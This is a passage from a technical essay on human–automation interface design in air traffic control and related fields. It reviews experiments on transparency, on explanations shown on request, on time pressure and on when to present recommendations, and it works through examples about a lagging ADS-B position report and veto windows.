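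Controllers used the resolver in 22 per cent of the conflicts displayed to them, most often with eight or nine minutes to spare. They called it 354 times, and in 72 cases it found no solution within its limits and notified them that the attempt had failed. A reply naming the aircraft or limit that blocked each option would have shown them where to look next. In one case, a controller asked three times in a row without getting a solution, and the two aircraft later came too close. Homola and colleagues do not blame the tool for this, but the controller could not find out what was blocking a solution by repeating the request.

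Controllers rejected 54 per cent of the 258 solutions analysed. The rejection rate was 74 per cent for aircraft that needed a voice instruction and 47 per cent for aircraft with a data link. It was 75 per cent for aircraft under another controller's responsibility, which required extra coordination, and 51 per cent for aircraft under the controller's own. The effort of carrying out a solution, as well as the solution's quality, therefore seems to have influenced the decision.

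After a rejection, the most common next step was to try the other aircraft in the pair. Controllers still gave the tool an average confidence rating of 5.5 out of 7, and they used it as often in later sessions as in earlier ones. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers were sometimes "testing the waters", using a trial plan to learn how a change would affect the surrounding traffic. If so, they could still have learned what they wanted to know from a rejected plan. The study had five controllers and no comparison without the tool, so it cannot show whether what they learned led to better decisions.

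### An experiment with lagging position reports

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether links between conflict zones and aircraft help people catch wrong advice. They used the same 7.5-mile lag as in the worked example. The 16 participants were staff and students who already knew the solution space diagram, but none had worked as a controller. They supervised software that occasionally recommended how to resolve a conflict or direct an aircraft to its exit point. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and the software carried it out if they did neither. The sector held about 11 aircraft, all at the same altitude. Traffic moved at three times normal speed, so the 30 seconds covered 90 seconds of flight.

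All participants could open the diagram for any aircraft. For eight of them, clicking a conflict zone also highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and hovering over an aircraft highlighted its zone. The other eight had to match zones to aircraft by the zones' shapes and directions. Each participant completed four scored runs, covering simple and complex traffic with and without a fault, and each run contained four recommendations. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft's ADS-B position lagged behind its radar symbol, which made three of the four recommendations wrong.

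Participants knew that position errors could occur, but not how many aircraft would have one or what form it would take. They thought aloud as they worked. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct only if the participant identified the aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind the radar.

In complex traffic, participants with the links diagnosed the fault significantly more often (*p* = 0.046). In simple traffic the links made no significant difference, perhaps because a misplaced zone is easier to spot when aircraft follow one another in a stream. The group with links also rejected more of the wrong advice, but not significantly more, and both groups accepted wrong advice quite often. One participant in each group never rejected a wrong recommendation. The links had no significant effect on the acceptance of correct advice or on workload.

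In simple traffic with a fault, the group with links took significantly longer to respond and opened significantly more diagrams, although the researchers had expected the links to save time and reduce searching. Seeing which aircraft caused a zone seems to have prompted people to look into other aircraft as well.

The order in which people searched may have mattered. It is most efficient to click the zones closest to the proposed heading first, which narrows the search to one or a few aircraft, and then hover over any that remain in doubt. Most participants relied mainly on hovering, which can mean checking ten other aircraft to find the one that matters. The researchers had not taught the efficient order, to avoid biasing the results, and only three people discovered it. Two of them rejected most of the wrong advice, but one participant without the links did about as well, so the two may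 simply have been among the most careful participants.

Accepting a faulty recommendation was a poor sign that a participant had missed the fault. Participants could steer an aircraft themselves only after it had received a recommendation, and ten of the 16 used the recommendations mainly to take over as much of the traffic as possible. Accepting was more convenient than rejecting because its button was above the reject button and, after a conflict, it left participants with one later instruction to give instead of two. A participant could therefore recognise wrong advice, accept it and then correct the aircraft's course, which would be scored as a failure to catch the error.

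Other participants noticed an error but misunderstood it, so they accepted wrong advice. They thought the reported position was off to one side of the aircraft's track, when it was behind the aircraft. A sideways error would make the conflict zone look too wide or too narrow, so they judged the advice inefficient but safe. After accepting it, they adjusted the course and had to intervene again later because the real fault was still there.

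A rejection was no clearer, because a participant might reject sound advice to use another solution. The links may have encouraged this by drawing attention to alternatives, and the group with the links gave more instructions to change speed. The researchers see a dilemma for designers, because displaying every workable action helps people judge advice but also gives them more reasons to disagree with it.

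The improvement in diagnosis barely reached statistical significance in an experiment with eight people per group and many comparisons, so it needs confirmation with professional controllers. Meanwhile, designers can build the efficient search order into the interface. When the controller opens a turn, the display can immediately highlight the aircraft causing the nearest conflict zone and show both its radar and ADS-B positions. The interface should also have a separate button for taking control of the aircraft that the advice is for, so that controllers can steer it without first accepting the advice.

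## Choosing what is shown at once and what is shown on request

The link to B's position report helps only a controller who opens it. Fixed transparency would avoid this by showing B's radar and ADS-B positions beside every recommendation, even though the two positions nearly always agree.

Fixed transparency also has more experimental support. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which adding or increasing transparency had a large effect on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium effect on their speed. People also depended more on the automation, which helps when its advice is right but does harm when it is wrong.

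Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) set out the argument for on-request transparency in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. People pay attention to information they expect to be valuable. Someone who chooses to open a view presumably expects it to be useful and may read it properly, whereas people can stop noticing a permanent panel.

But people tend to avoid mental effort, and they often accept advice even when evidence against it is in plain view. They may also misjudge when they need help. Because of the lagging position report, the software recommended turning A left by only 2.4 degrees, which looks like a minor correction to an easy conflict. A controller who opened details only for difficult cases would probably not open them here.

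### Asking for reasons or being led through them

In a simulation with several vehicles, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared making people step through the software's explanation in a fixed order with letting them ask for information as they needed it. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people who could ask opened the fuller view on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster and trusted the software more than those who stepped through everything, and they were about as accurate.

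The experiment compared explanations shown on request with a forced sequence, not with a display that showed everything at once. A forced sequence takes time even when nobody needs it. If stepping through an explanation takes 10 seconds, people who skip it on 32 per cent of trials would save an average of 3.2 seconds a trial without reading or thinking any faster. A single screen with the whole explanation would also let people skip parts by not looking at them. The experiment therefore gives designers a good reason not to make operators page through an explanation, but it doesn't show that hiding information until someone asks is better than displaying it.

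### Two experiments with a free choice of view

Tatasciore and colleagues made the missing comparison in a study where students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, based on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. These capabilities had different weights in each mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. Software recommended one vehicle and was right on 80 per cent of missions. When it was wrong, it had overlooked one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

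The brief view showed only how the software weighted the capabilities. The fuller view added which vehicle the software rated better on each capability, and a bar chart showing how it calculated each score. If the software had failed to account for rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the vehicle's bar. A tenth of the missions with correct advice contained an error too small to change the recommendation, so participants could not safely reject advice just because they had found a mistake.

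Every participant worked with the brief view, with the fuller view, and with the freedom to choose between them. The two experiments differed in how they offered that choice.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 students | 88 students |
| Fixed views | Brief and fuller mixed within one block of 100 missions | Separate blocks of 50 missions |
| When participants chose | After a 6-second preview without the advice | At any time during the mission |
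| Missions on which they chose the fuller view | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| Participants who always chose it | 5.5% | 13.6% |

In both experiments, sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, was not significantly different with free choice than with either fixed view. Free choice did raise the hit rate, the share of correct recommendations that people accept. In the first experiment, the hit rate was 88 per cent with the brief view, 91 per cent with free choice and 92 per cent with the fuller view. But the correct rejection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, did not change significantly. Participants had become more inclined to accept advice in general, a change in response bias.

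Free choice had little advantage on the other measures. In the first experiment, participants reported a higher workload after the free-choice block than after the fixed block, although the free-choice block was half as long. The second experiment showed no such difference, and participants trusted the software more with free choice than with the brief view. They made correct decisions faster with the fixed fuller view than with the brief one, but their speed with free choice did not differ significantly from either.

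People opened the fuller view mainly when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated difficulty before choosing a view, and the missions for which they chose the fuller one averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Stated risk made no significant difference. The researchers labelled some missions high-risk and warned that a wrong choice on these would cost more of a cash bonus, but participants chose the fuller view on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones. Losing part of a bonus is a weak substitute for losing an aircraft, though an earlier study that used the same kind of bonus did find more checking when the risk was higher.

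Opening a view on fewer than half of the missions limits how much good it can do. Suppose that people catch 60 per cent of wrong recommendations with the brief view and would catch 80 per cent with the fuller view always on. If they open it on 43 per cent of missions, whether or not the advice is wrong, and catch every error when they do, the total is

0.43 × 100 + 0.57 × 60 = 77.2 per cent.

Even if people checked the advice perfectly whenever they opened the view, on-request transparency would therefore do worse than the permanent display. It can match the permanent display only if people open the view more often when the advice is wrong, and perceived difficulty is not a reliable sign of wrong advice.

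The null result for accuracy in these experiments does not show that a designer can safely hide the facts of the situation. The map always showed the vehicles' capabilities and the conditions that affected them, so participants who never opened the fuller view could still work out the right answer. The fuller view mainly added the software's calculation. It also appeared instantly and fitted easily on the screen, so the experiments could not test the main practical benefit of on-request transparency, which is to reduce clutter.

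The participants were novices who were still improving during the experiment, and experienced operators might choose better moments to open the view. The researchers also could not tell whether opening it helped, because participants probably opened it on the harder missions.

Given the two research groups' results, a designer can let operators skip an explanation, which seems to save time compared with a forced sequence. The results don't support using on-request transparency to make people check more carefully. The fixed fuller view has no clear advantage in catching wrong advice either, since a pooled analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues found that it improved the hit rate but not the correct rejection rate. The choice can therefore depend largely on space and time, except for information that every operator must see. Nearly a quarter of the participants in the second experiment never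 opened the fuller view, so they would have missed a warning placed there.

### How much detail to put in a view

Once an operator has opened a view, more detail may still make it harder to use. *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (Wang, 2023), a Virginia Tech dissertation, studied this in simulated searches for people lost in the wilderness. A computer model simulated where the person might have walked. Twenty-five students used its results to assign four search teams to segments of a map, with up to five rounds to find the person. Each student used four views of the model, listed here from least to most detailed. The ratings are medians out of 7.

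| View | What it shows | Transparency rating | Trust rating | Median time per round (rings = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | Four circles with a 25, 50, 75 or 95% chance of containing the person | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Shaded segments | The probability for each search segment | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Heat map | Variation in probability within and between segments | 5.8 | 5.2 | 1.02 |
| Paths | The simulated routes behind the probabilities | 5.0 | 5.3 | 1.37 |

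The transparency rating, which measured how well the students felt they understood the model, peaked at the heat map and was significantly lower for the more detailed paths. The paths also took significantly longer to use than any other view. The extra detail did not make decisions worse, however. Students tended to find the lost person in fewer rounds with the paths than with the rings, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

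The shaded segments produced the lowest workload, significantly lower than the rings did. Wang suggests that this was because the shading showed probabilities by segment, and the students had to send each team to a segment. A search planner could see the shaded segments by default and open the paths when a probability looked wrong. In air traffic control, the corresponding default is a display of permitted headings, because controllers assign headings.

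The best level of detail may differ for other tasks. In Wang's second study, the most detailed of the fixed views received the highest transparency ratings. The views in the first study differed in appearance as well as detail, and a heat map may simply be more pleasant to read than tangled lines. That study also did not vary the model's reliability, so it can't show which view would help a planner notice that the model was wrong.

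Wang also tried a display that adjusted its level of detail to each participant's current trust. Trust grew about as quickly and reached about the same level as with the most detailed view, even though the screen showed less information. But safe use depends on whether the trust is justified. If an operator trusts the software because of a false position report, trust is a poor guide to how much the display should show.

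### Showing the constraints before the recommendation

A designer can also show the constraints and options first and add a recommendation later, or not at all. Operators who see the advice first tend to start from it and look for reasons to reject it, whereas seeing the constraints first lets them form a plan and then compare it with the advice.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of software for choosing an airport to divert to. Thirty-two professional pilots took part in a flight simulator, eight for each version. All four versions showed a table of nearby airports with the runway, weather, flying time and fuel that would remain on arrival. The first showed only this table. The second also recommended up to three airports and coloured cells yellow where an airport barely met a criterion and red where it failed. The third used the colours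 as hints throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. The fourth gave hints during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but had no data on the many other Hamburg-bound aircraft that would also be heading there. The scenario was based on a real event in which Hanover filled up.

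| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Hints, no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |

Only the version with recommendations alone differed significantly from the plain table. With eight pilots in each group, the differences between the other versions may be due to chance. The researchers had told every pilot beforehand that the software did not consider anything missing from the table, yet six of the eight pilots in the recommendations-only group overlooked the traffic. A general warning during training is therefore a weak safeguard against missing a constraint that the software does not model. A specific note beside the advice, such as "Traffic at Hanover not considered", would be visible when the pilot decides, although the study did not test one.

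The coloured hints also influenced the pilots. Berlin was a workable choice, but its runway was slightly wet, and the software marked this in red. Many pilots found the mark hard to ignore even though they judged the runway safe, and some favoured airports without any marks. A designer who removes the recommendation but keeps strong colours may still steer the decision. Red should be reserved for options that a hard limit rules out, and a less prominent mark should be used for conditions that only deserve attention.

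Recommendations did not save time compared with hints. In a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots who saw hints and then recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who saw only recommendations, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.073). Many of the faster group had already picked Casablanca in case they needed to land quickly, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who had not prepared this way had to check the recommendation first.

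This advantage depended on the plan remaining valid. When an engine failed in another scenario, pilots spent several minutes dealing with it before they chose an airport, and by then the aircraft's position had changed. After the closure of Hamburg, pilots who had prepared for an urgent landing instead needed an airport close to their destination. This is another reason to mark what has changed since the operator last looked.

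In interviews and while using the software, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what it took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport. One pilot suggested an empty column for factors that the software did not cover. The crew could record the traffic at Hanover there, and would see a gap until they did. However, the pilots worked alone, and in a real cockpit the second pilot might have mentioned the traffic.

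### Leaving the recommendation out

Leaving out the recommendation entirely can make decisions much slower. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 members of the public to decide whether a given theme linked some of the words in a set of 16. The AI support was right 70 per cent of the time. With hypothesis-led support, people explored the evidence for and against the theme but received no answer. They took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation, and overall accuracy did not differ.

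Recommendations changed the kind of error people were inclined to make. All three groups that received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people without AI did, and the change was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. Hypothesis-led support did not significantly change how much evidence people needed. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because it cannot be detected from accuracy alone.

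Whether the shift is harmful depends on the task. People without AI were very cautious about saying that a theme was present, so a recommendation that made them less cautious may have corrected an existing bias. In safety-critical work, the answer depends on the consequences of each type of error. Requiring less evidence to answer yes is dangerous when the question is "Is this turn safe?", but when the question is "Is there a conflict?", it would cause more false alarms and fewer missed conflicts.

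An experiment with the vehicle task supports keeping recommendations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose vehicles with and without recommendations, and different groups received different amounts of information about the software's calculations. Students chose the right vehicle on 89 per cent of missions with recommendations and 85 per cent without. Their correct decisions took 16.1 seconds with recommendations and 17.4 seconds without. The software recommended the right vehicle on 82.5 per cent of missions, so students did better with its advice than they would have by always following it.

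Without a recommendation, the students correctly judged whether the software's information was accurate 94 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when they had one. This suggests they examined the information more closely, but the difference is small. Extra information improved their choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with it. These figures are averages over all missions, most of which had correct advice, so the gain in accuracy does not show that the students caught more wrong recommendations.

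The case for omitting recommendations is therefore weak in general, but it is stronger where operators have time to think and often have information that the software lacks, as the pilots did about traffic. When time is shorter, the software can show the constraints early and the recommendation later. In the conflict between A and B, it could display the permitted headings as soon as it predicts the conflict, before it proposes a turn. The controller would then have a chance to see the situation before the 30-second veto period begins.

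### A rule for each item

Designers can decide where to show each item of information by assuming that the operator will never open the fuller view. An item belongs beside the recommendation if, without it, the operator could accept an unsafe action with no warning on the screen. It can be shown on request if it only explains why the software ranked one safe action above another. No experiment has tested this rule as a whole, but it takes account of the people who never open the fuller view and of the pilots who overlooked an unmodelled constraint.

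| Information | When to show it | Example for the recommended turn |
|---|---|---|
| Binding safety limits | Always | "6.0 NM from B; the legal minimum is 5 NM." |
| Stale or conflicting data | Whenever the age or mismatch could affect safety | "B's radar and ADS-B positions differ by 7.5 NM." |
| Relevant constraints that the software does not model | Always | "Thunderstorms not considered." |
| Derivation of the advice | On request | The grid, the cost function and the routes the software rejected |

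The list of unmodelled constraints needs the most care, because operators will stop reading a long list that never changes. The designer can link each row marked "No" in the constraint table to the actions it affects. A recommended turn would then come with a note about thunderstorms, and a recommended diversion with one about traffic and runway closures at the new airport. When someone enters the missing information, the note should show what they entered and when, because a report that a runway is open can go out of date.

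Whether some items should be shown at once depends on how the software uses them. The route-finding grid can usually be shown on request, because not knowing about it may lead a controller to accept a slightly longer route but not a dangerous one. But if the grid is so coarse that the software finds no route when a safe one exists, the controller needs to know this before giving up on finding one. The message should then read "No route found on the search grid", with the permitted headings beside it, because "No safe route" would be false.

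## Fitting the explanation to the time available

A note such as "No route found on the search grid" helps only if the controller has time to read and act on it. How much explanation to offer therefore depends on how many seconds an operator has left after doing everything else the recommendation requires.

### A time budget

The time left for checking a recommendation is

deadline − time to notice − time to decide − time to act − time for the action to take effect.

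The table applies this to the turn with the 30-second veto window. When the advice appears, the first controller is already watching the two aircraft, and the second is talking to another pilot. The figures are illustrative, and a design team would measure its own in a simulator.

| Step | Attentive controller | Busy controller |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 s | 30 s |
| Notice and read the advice | 6 s | 16 s |
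| Decide | 5 s | 5 s |
| Click accept or reject | 2 s | 2 s |
| Software cancels the turn | 1 s | 1 s |
| Left for checking | 16 s | 6 s |

The attentive controller has time for the nine-second path from the turn to B's position report, but the busy one does not. Both have time for the three-second shortcut to the oldest position report.

The veto deadline has to leave the controller enough time to resolve the conflict after a veto. In the example used for the solution space diagram, the smallest safe turn grows to 30.8 degrees after one minute, so a controller who wants to turn A by no more than about 31 degrees needs A to start turning within 60 seconds. If the controller takes 15 seconds to choose a heading and say it, and the pilot takes another 15 to acknowledge the instruction and begin the turn, the controller has to veto by the 30-second mark, which is when the window closes. If the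 software took 10 seconds to produce its advice, the window would stay open until the 40-second mark, but a veto in its last 10 seconds would come too late for that turn. To veto in time, the attentive controller would have 6 seconds for checking instead of 16.

The time budget should also allow for slow responses. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) recorded how long people took to make a final decision after seeing a software suggestion, with no deadline. The median was 5.9 seconds, but the mean was 13.2 seconds because some people took several minutes. A budget based on the median would be too short for half of the decisions.

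### When a check is worth its time

Having time for a check does not make it worthwhile. The earlier condition for a worthwhile check can also show how long the check should take. If each second of delay costs *c*, a check lasting *t* seconds pays when

*p · d · L* > *c · t*.

Suppose the software is wrong 20 per cent of the time (*p*), a check exposes 60 per cent of the errors (*d*), an error does 100 units of harm (*L*) and each second of delay does 1 unit (*c*). The check prevents an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12 units of harm, so it is worth up to 12 seconds of delay. If the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 seconds. The nine-second path to B's position report would be worth taking in the first case but not in the second.

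These are upper limits, and a short check can be better even when a long one is worth the time. For example, a mark that appears beside the advice when radar and ADS-B disagree might take one second to read and expose 40 per cent of the errors.

| Check | Net gain, software right 80% of the time | Net gain, software right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full path: 9 seconds, exposes 60% of errors | 12 − 9 = 3 | 3 − 9 = −6 |
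| Warning mark: 1 second, exposes 40% of errors | 8 − 1 = 7 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The rule leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads the operator to reject correct advice. If this happens in 5 per cent of checks on correct advice and causes a loss of 50 each time, the average loss per check is 0.8 × 0.05 × 50 = 2 with the less reliable software, so the check is worth 10 seconds instead of 12. With the more reliable software the average loss is about 2.4, so the check is worth only 0.6 seconds. A display that operators often misread can therefore do more harm as the software improves.

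The rule also treats every second of delay as equally harmful. In practice, the harm may stay close to zero for some time and then jump when an action is no longer possible. A check should then take no longer than the time left in the budget, so the busy controller should stop after 6 seconds even if the rule allows 12. Where an error means a collision, *L* may be so large that the rule would justify several minutes of checking, leaving the deadline as the only practical limit.

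Finally, *p* varies between recommendations. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports two experiments in which students steered a ship to avoid another while software advised them which way to turn. In the second, with 56 students, the advice was wrong on 41 per cent of the difficult problems, 27 per cent of the moderate ones and none of the easy ones. With the values of *d*, *L* and *c* used above, a check would be worth about 25 seconds on a difficult problem and nothing on an easy one.

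Half of the students saw the software's confidence rating for each recommendation. They followed 75 per cent of the advice to turn, compared with 72 per cent for the others, which was not a significant difference. The ratings did not help them reject wrong advice either. They ranged only from 65 per cent on the hardest problems to 80 per cent on the easiest, so they barely reflected how much the error rate varied. A student who took a rating of 80 per cent literally would have spent up to 12 seconds checking advice that was never wrong. Both groups followed the advice less often on difficult problems, perhaps because feedback after each problem had shown them where the software failed.

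In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions and could pay a small financial penalty to verify the software's advice with a calculator. They verified more often, and rejected more wrong advice, when a bad decision risked a larger loss. Greater transparency reduced verification without making decisions more accurate. Participants may have treated the fuller display as a substitute for checking.

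### What a shorter deadline does

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) is the most direct test of whether transparency compensates for having less time, and it used the same kind of vehicle task. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the software's advice. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy, trust and perceived usability, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

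Some invented figures show how both results can hold. Suppose users with a brief display decide correctly 80 per cent of the time when they have 25 seconds and 70 per cent when they have 12, while users with a fuller display do so 85 and 75 per cent of the time. The fuller display is better at either deadline, but the shorter deadline lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points with both displays. A designer who halves the veto window cannot expect a better explanation to restore the lost accuracy, although the explanation may still be worth having.

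Reading an explanation also takes time. Spillner's 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the software's suggestion and then made a final choice. Three groups also saw how much each fact about the student had contributed to the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text. Compared with people who saw only the suggestion, those with highlighting took 1.9 times as long over the final choice, those with the bar chart 3.2 times and those with text 4.0 times.

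The controller in the time budget takes 5 seconds to decide. If the same ratios held, highlighting would add 4.5 seconds, a bar chart 11 seconds and text 15 seconds. Any one of these would fit into the attentive controller's 16 seconds, though text would barely fit, while the busy controller would have time only for highlighting. The ratios come from members of the public who had no deadline, and people in a hurry would probably skim.

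The extra seconds did not clearly help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. When the software disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. The bar chart and the text made switching more likely. Among people with no experience of AI who read the text, the switching rates were 77 per cent for right suggestions and 73 per cent for wrong ones. Spillner and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so these comparisons are exploratory.

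Many participants did not read the explanations closely. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87 per cent of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. The software agreed with everyone's first choice in that task, and across the study people spent only about half as long on the final choice when the software agreed with them. A controller could easily accept the harmless-looking 2.4-degree turn in the same way.

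In other experiments, by contrast, Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that greater transparency led to faster correct decisions in the vehicle task and more accurate use of the software. The results probably differ because the fuller display in the vehicle task did part of the calculation for people, whereas Spillner's participants had already made up their minds and just had more to read. An explanation is therefore more likely to save time when it does a calculation the operator would otherwise do, as the solution space diagram does.

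### Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

Under time pressure, it also matters whether people see the advice before or after forming their own judgement. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage. In one experiment, the software gave its advice before people inspected the image, and the shorter time lowered performance as much with the software as without it. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter time lowered performance only among those who worked without the software.

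This favours giving advice second, although the comparison is between two separate experiments. In both, people using the software mostly did worse than the software would have alone, so they must often have overruled it when it was right.

Advice shown after people give their own answer can take up too much time when they control their own pace. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a fictional alien from its symptoms and a set of rules. The software recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a workable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Some people saw the recommendation and its explanation with the puzzle, others saw them after giving their own answer, and others got a random mixture that included puzzles with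 no help. Two clocks created time pressure, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. People could still answer after the 60 seconds ran out, so the pressure was milder than in a veto window.

In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without the clocks. Without clocks, the timing of the advice did not significantly affect accuracy, speed or reliance on faulty advice. With clocks, people who saw the advice first were faster than the others and equally accurate, but they agreed more often with advice that was wrong or inferior. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that early advice offers the better balance of accuracy and time under pressure. That is reasonable when all errors are about equally serious, but in air traffic control the harm from one wrong turn can outweigh the benefit of saving many seconds.

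In an earlier experiment, with the clocks running, 159 people averaged 39 seconds a puzzle when the advice came first and 56 seconds when it came after their own answer. The 17-second difference is longer than the attentive controller's whole allowance for checking. A 30-second veto window is too short for a full independent decision followed by a second look.

These patterns may arise because people in a hurry stay close to whatever came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that fit this account. In one, people saw the software's prediction first, and with more time they moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people decided before seeing the advice, and with more time they were more willing to accept it. This strengthens the case for displaying the permitted headings before the veto window opens,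 since the advice would then come second without using any of the 30 seconds.

### Recommendations in a medical emergency

In an emergency department, the facts arrive while the clinician is deciding, so there may be no single moment to present advice. Mastrianni's team tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians trained in treating severe injuries. In each of 12 simulated cases based on real ones, participants decided whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recorded voice reported the findings for about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to answer.

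In three cases they had no software. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment when the voice finished. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
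|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no software | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against no software | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise a success rate of 55 per cent to about 69 per cent. The recommendation improved decisions, and neither display significantly changed how long people took. The experiment does not show that the recommendation was better than the information alone.

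Chance, or differences between the groups of cases, may account for part of the apparent benefit of recommendations. In about a third of the decisions in the recommendation condition, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When a correct recommendation did appear in time, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 cases. Answers that clinicians settled on before the end of the recording were right 64 per cent of the time in this condition, compared with 55 per cent with information alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Some of this gap may arise because early answers that clinicians later corrected were not counted, but there were few of these.

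Mastrianni and colleagues point out that showing the recommendation sooner would not by itself solve the problem. An early recommendation can stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment, but it is based on fewer findings and is more likely to be wrong. A display could show a provisional recommendation with the missing findings beside it, such as "Transfusion likely; abdomen not yet examined". The clinician would then know what could still change the advice, though the study did not test such a display.

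### Moving the explanation out of the critical moment

Operators can learn much of an explanation before they need it. The reason the software ranks one safe turn above another rarely changes between recommendations, but B's position changes constantly. A controller who already understands the ranking can use the available seconds to check B's position.

Training can turn a check into a habit that survives stress. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient under high stress. Their overall performance, communication and memory of the case suffered, but they still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps. The emergency clinicians interviewed for the paper likewise spoke of "falling to the level of training". A controller under pressure is therefore more likely to complete a fixed check, such as comparing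 the radar and ADS-B positions of the nearest conflicting aircraft, than to work out what to check.

Practice could begin with the full solution space diagram and no time limit. Trainees would open each zone, find the aircraft responsible and predict how the permitted headings would change. Instructors would then introduce the veto window and some wrong advice. They should also teach the efficient order for searching the zones, since few participants in the Delft experiment found it on their own.

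Training may need to start without the countdown. In the first puzzle experiment, people who had worked with the clocks kept much of their faster pace after the clocks disappeared. A trainee who first uses the software under time pressure might keep skipping checks when there is time for them. Neither the puzzles nor the paramedics' checklist closely resembles air traffic advice, so a training programme would need its own test.

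When users have little time to decide, a briefing beforehand can explain which variables the software uses. In the first experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 72 students had only 8 seconds to respond to each recommendation. In the simplified rules they had learned, a ship avoiding another should normally turn right and pass behind it, but a left turn was sometimes safer. The software in an earlier study had ignored this rule. The new version took it into account, along with safety and efficiency, and the researchers told the students so beforehand. A student who saw advice to turn left could therefore infer that the software had taken the rule into account but that other factors outweighed it.

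| Share of advice followed | Earlier study | With the new software and briefing |
|---|---|---|
| All correct advice to turn | 66% | 72% |
| Correct advice to turn left | 48% (63% elsewhere in the paper) | 61% |
| Wrong advice | 85% | 68% |

Students followed more correct advice and less wrong advice, which is encouraging. However, the two columns come from different experiments, and the software and scoring changed as well as the briefing. The paper gives two figures for left turns in the earlier study, and the higher one would mean no improvement there. It is also inconsistent about whether the ships ended up further apart than before. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for briefings, although a briefing has the advantage of taking none of the 8 seconds.

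Briefings are less suitable for reminding people what the software omits. Pilots warned before the flight still overlooked the traffic at Hanover, so such warnings belong beside the advice. Information about how developers built and tested the software is better given in advance. In a survey by Mastrianni and colleagues, only three of 19 physicians wanted an emergency display to show a model's performance. But some clinicians in the later experiment distrusted the recommendations because nobody had told them how the system learned to make them.

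Reviewers can use all the detail that was left off the screen during the event, provided the software stores each recommendation with its inputs, its binding constraints, the views the operator opened and the outcome. They should include accepted recommendations that caused no trouble, because a controller may have accepted a wrong turn and then corrected the aircraft's course. They can use the results to improve the constraint table and to estimate *p* and *d* more accurately when deciding which checks to build.

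Review can also reveal people who accept almost every recommendation. In the puzzle experiments, those who relied heavily on faulty advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. But ordinary work gives little evidence about any one person. If software makes 20 recommendations a shift and 95 per cent are right, a controller sees about one wrong recommendation a shift. Observing 30 would take about 30 shifts, while a simulator can present that many in an afternoon.

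### One minute to identify an aircraft

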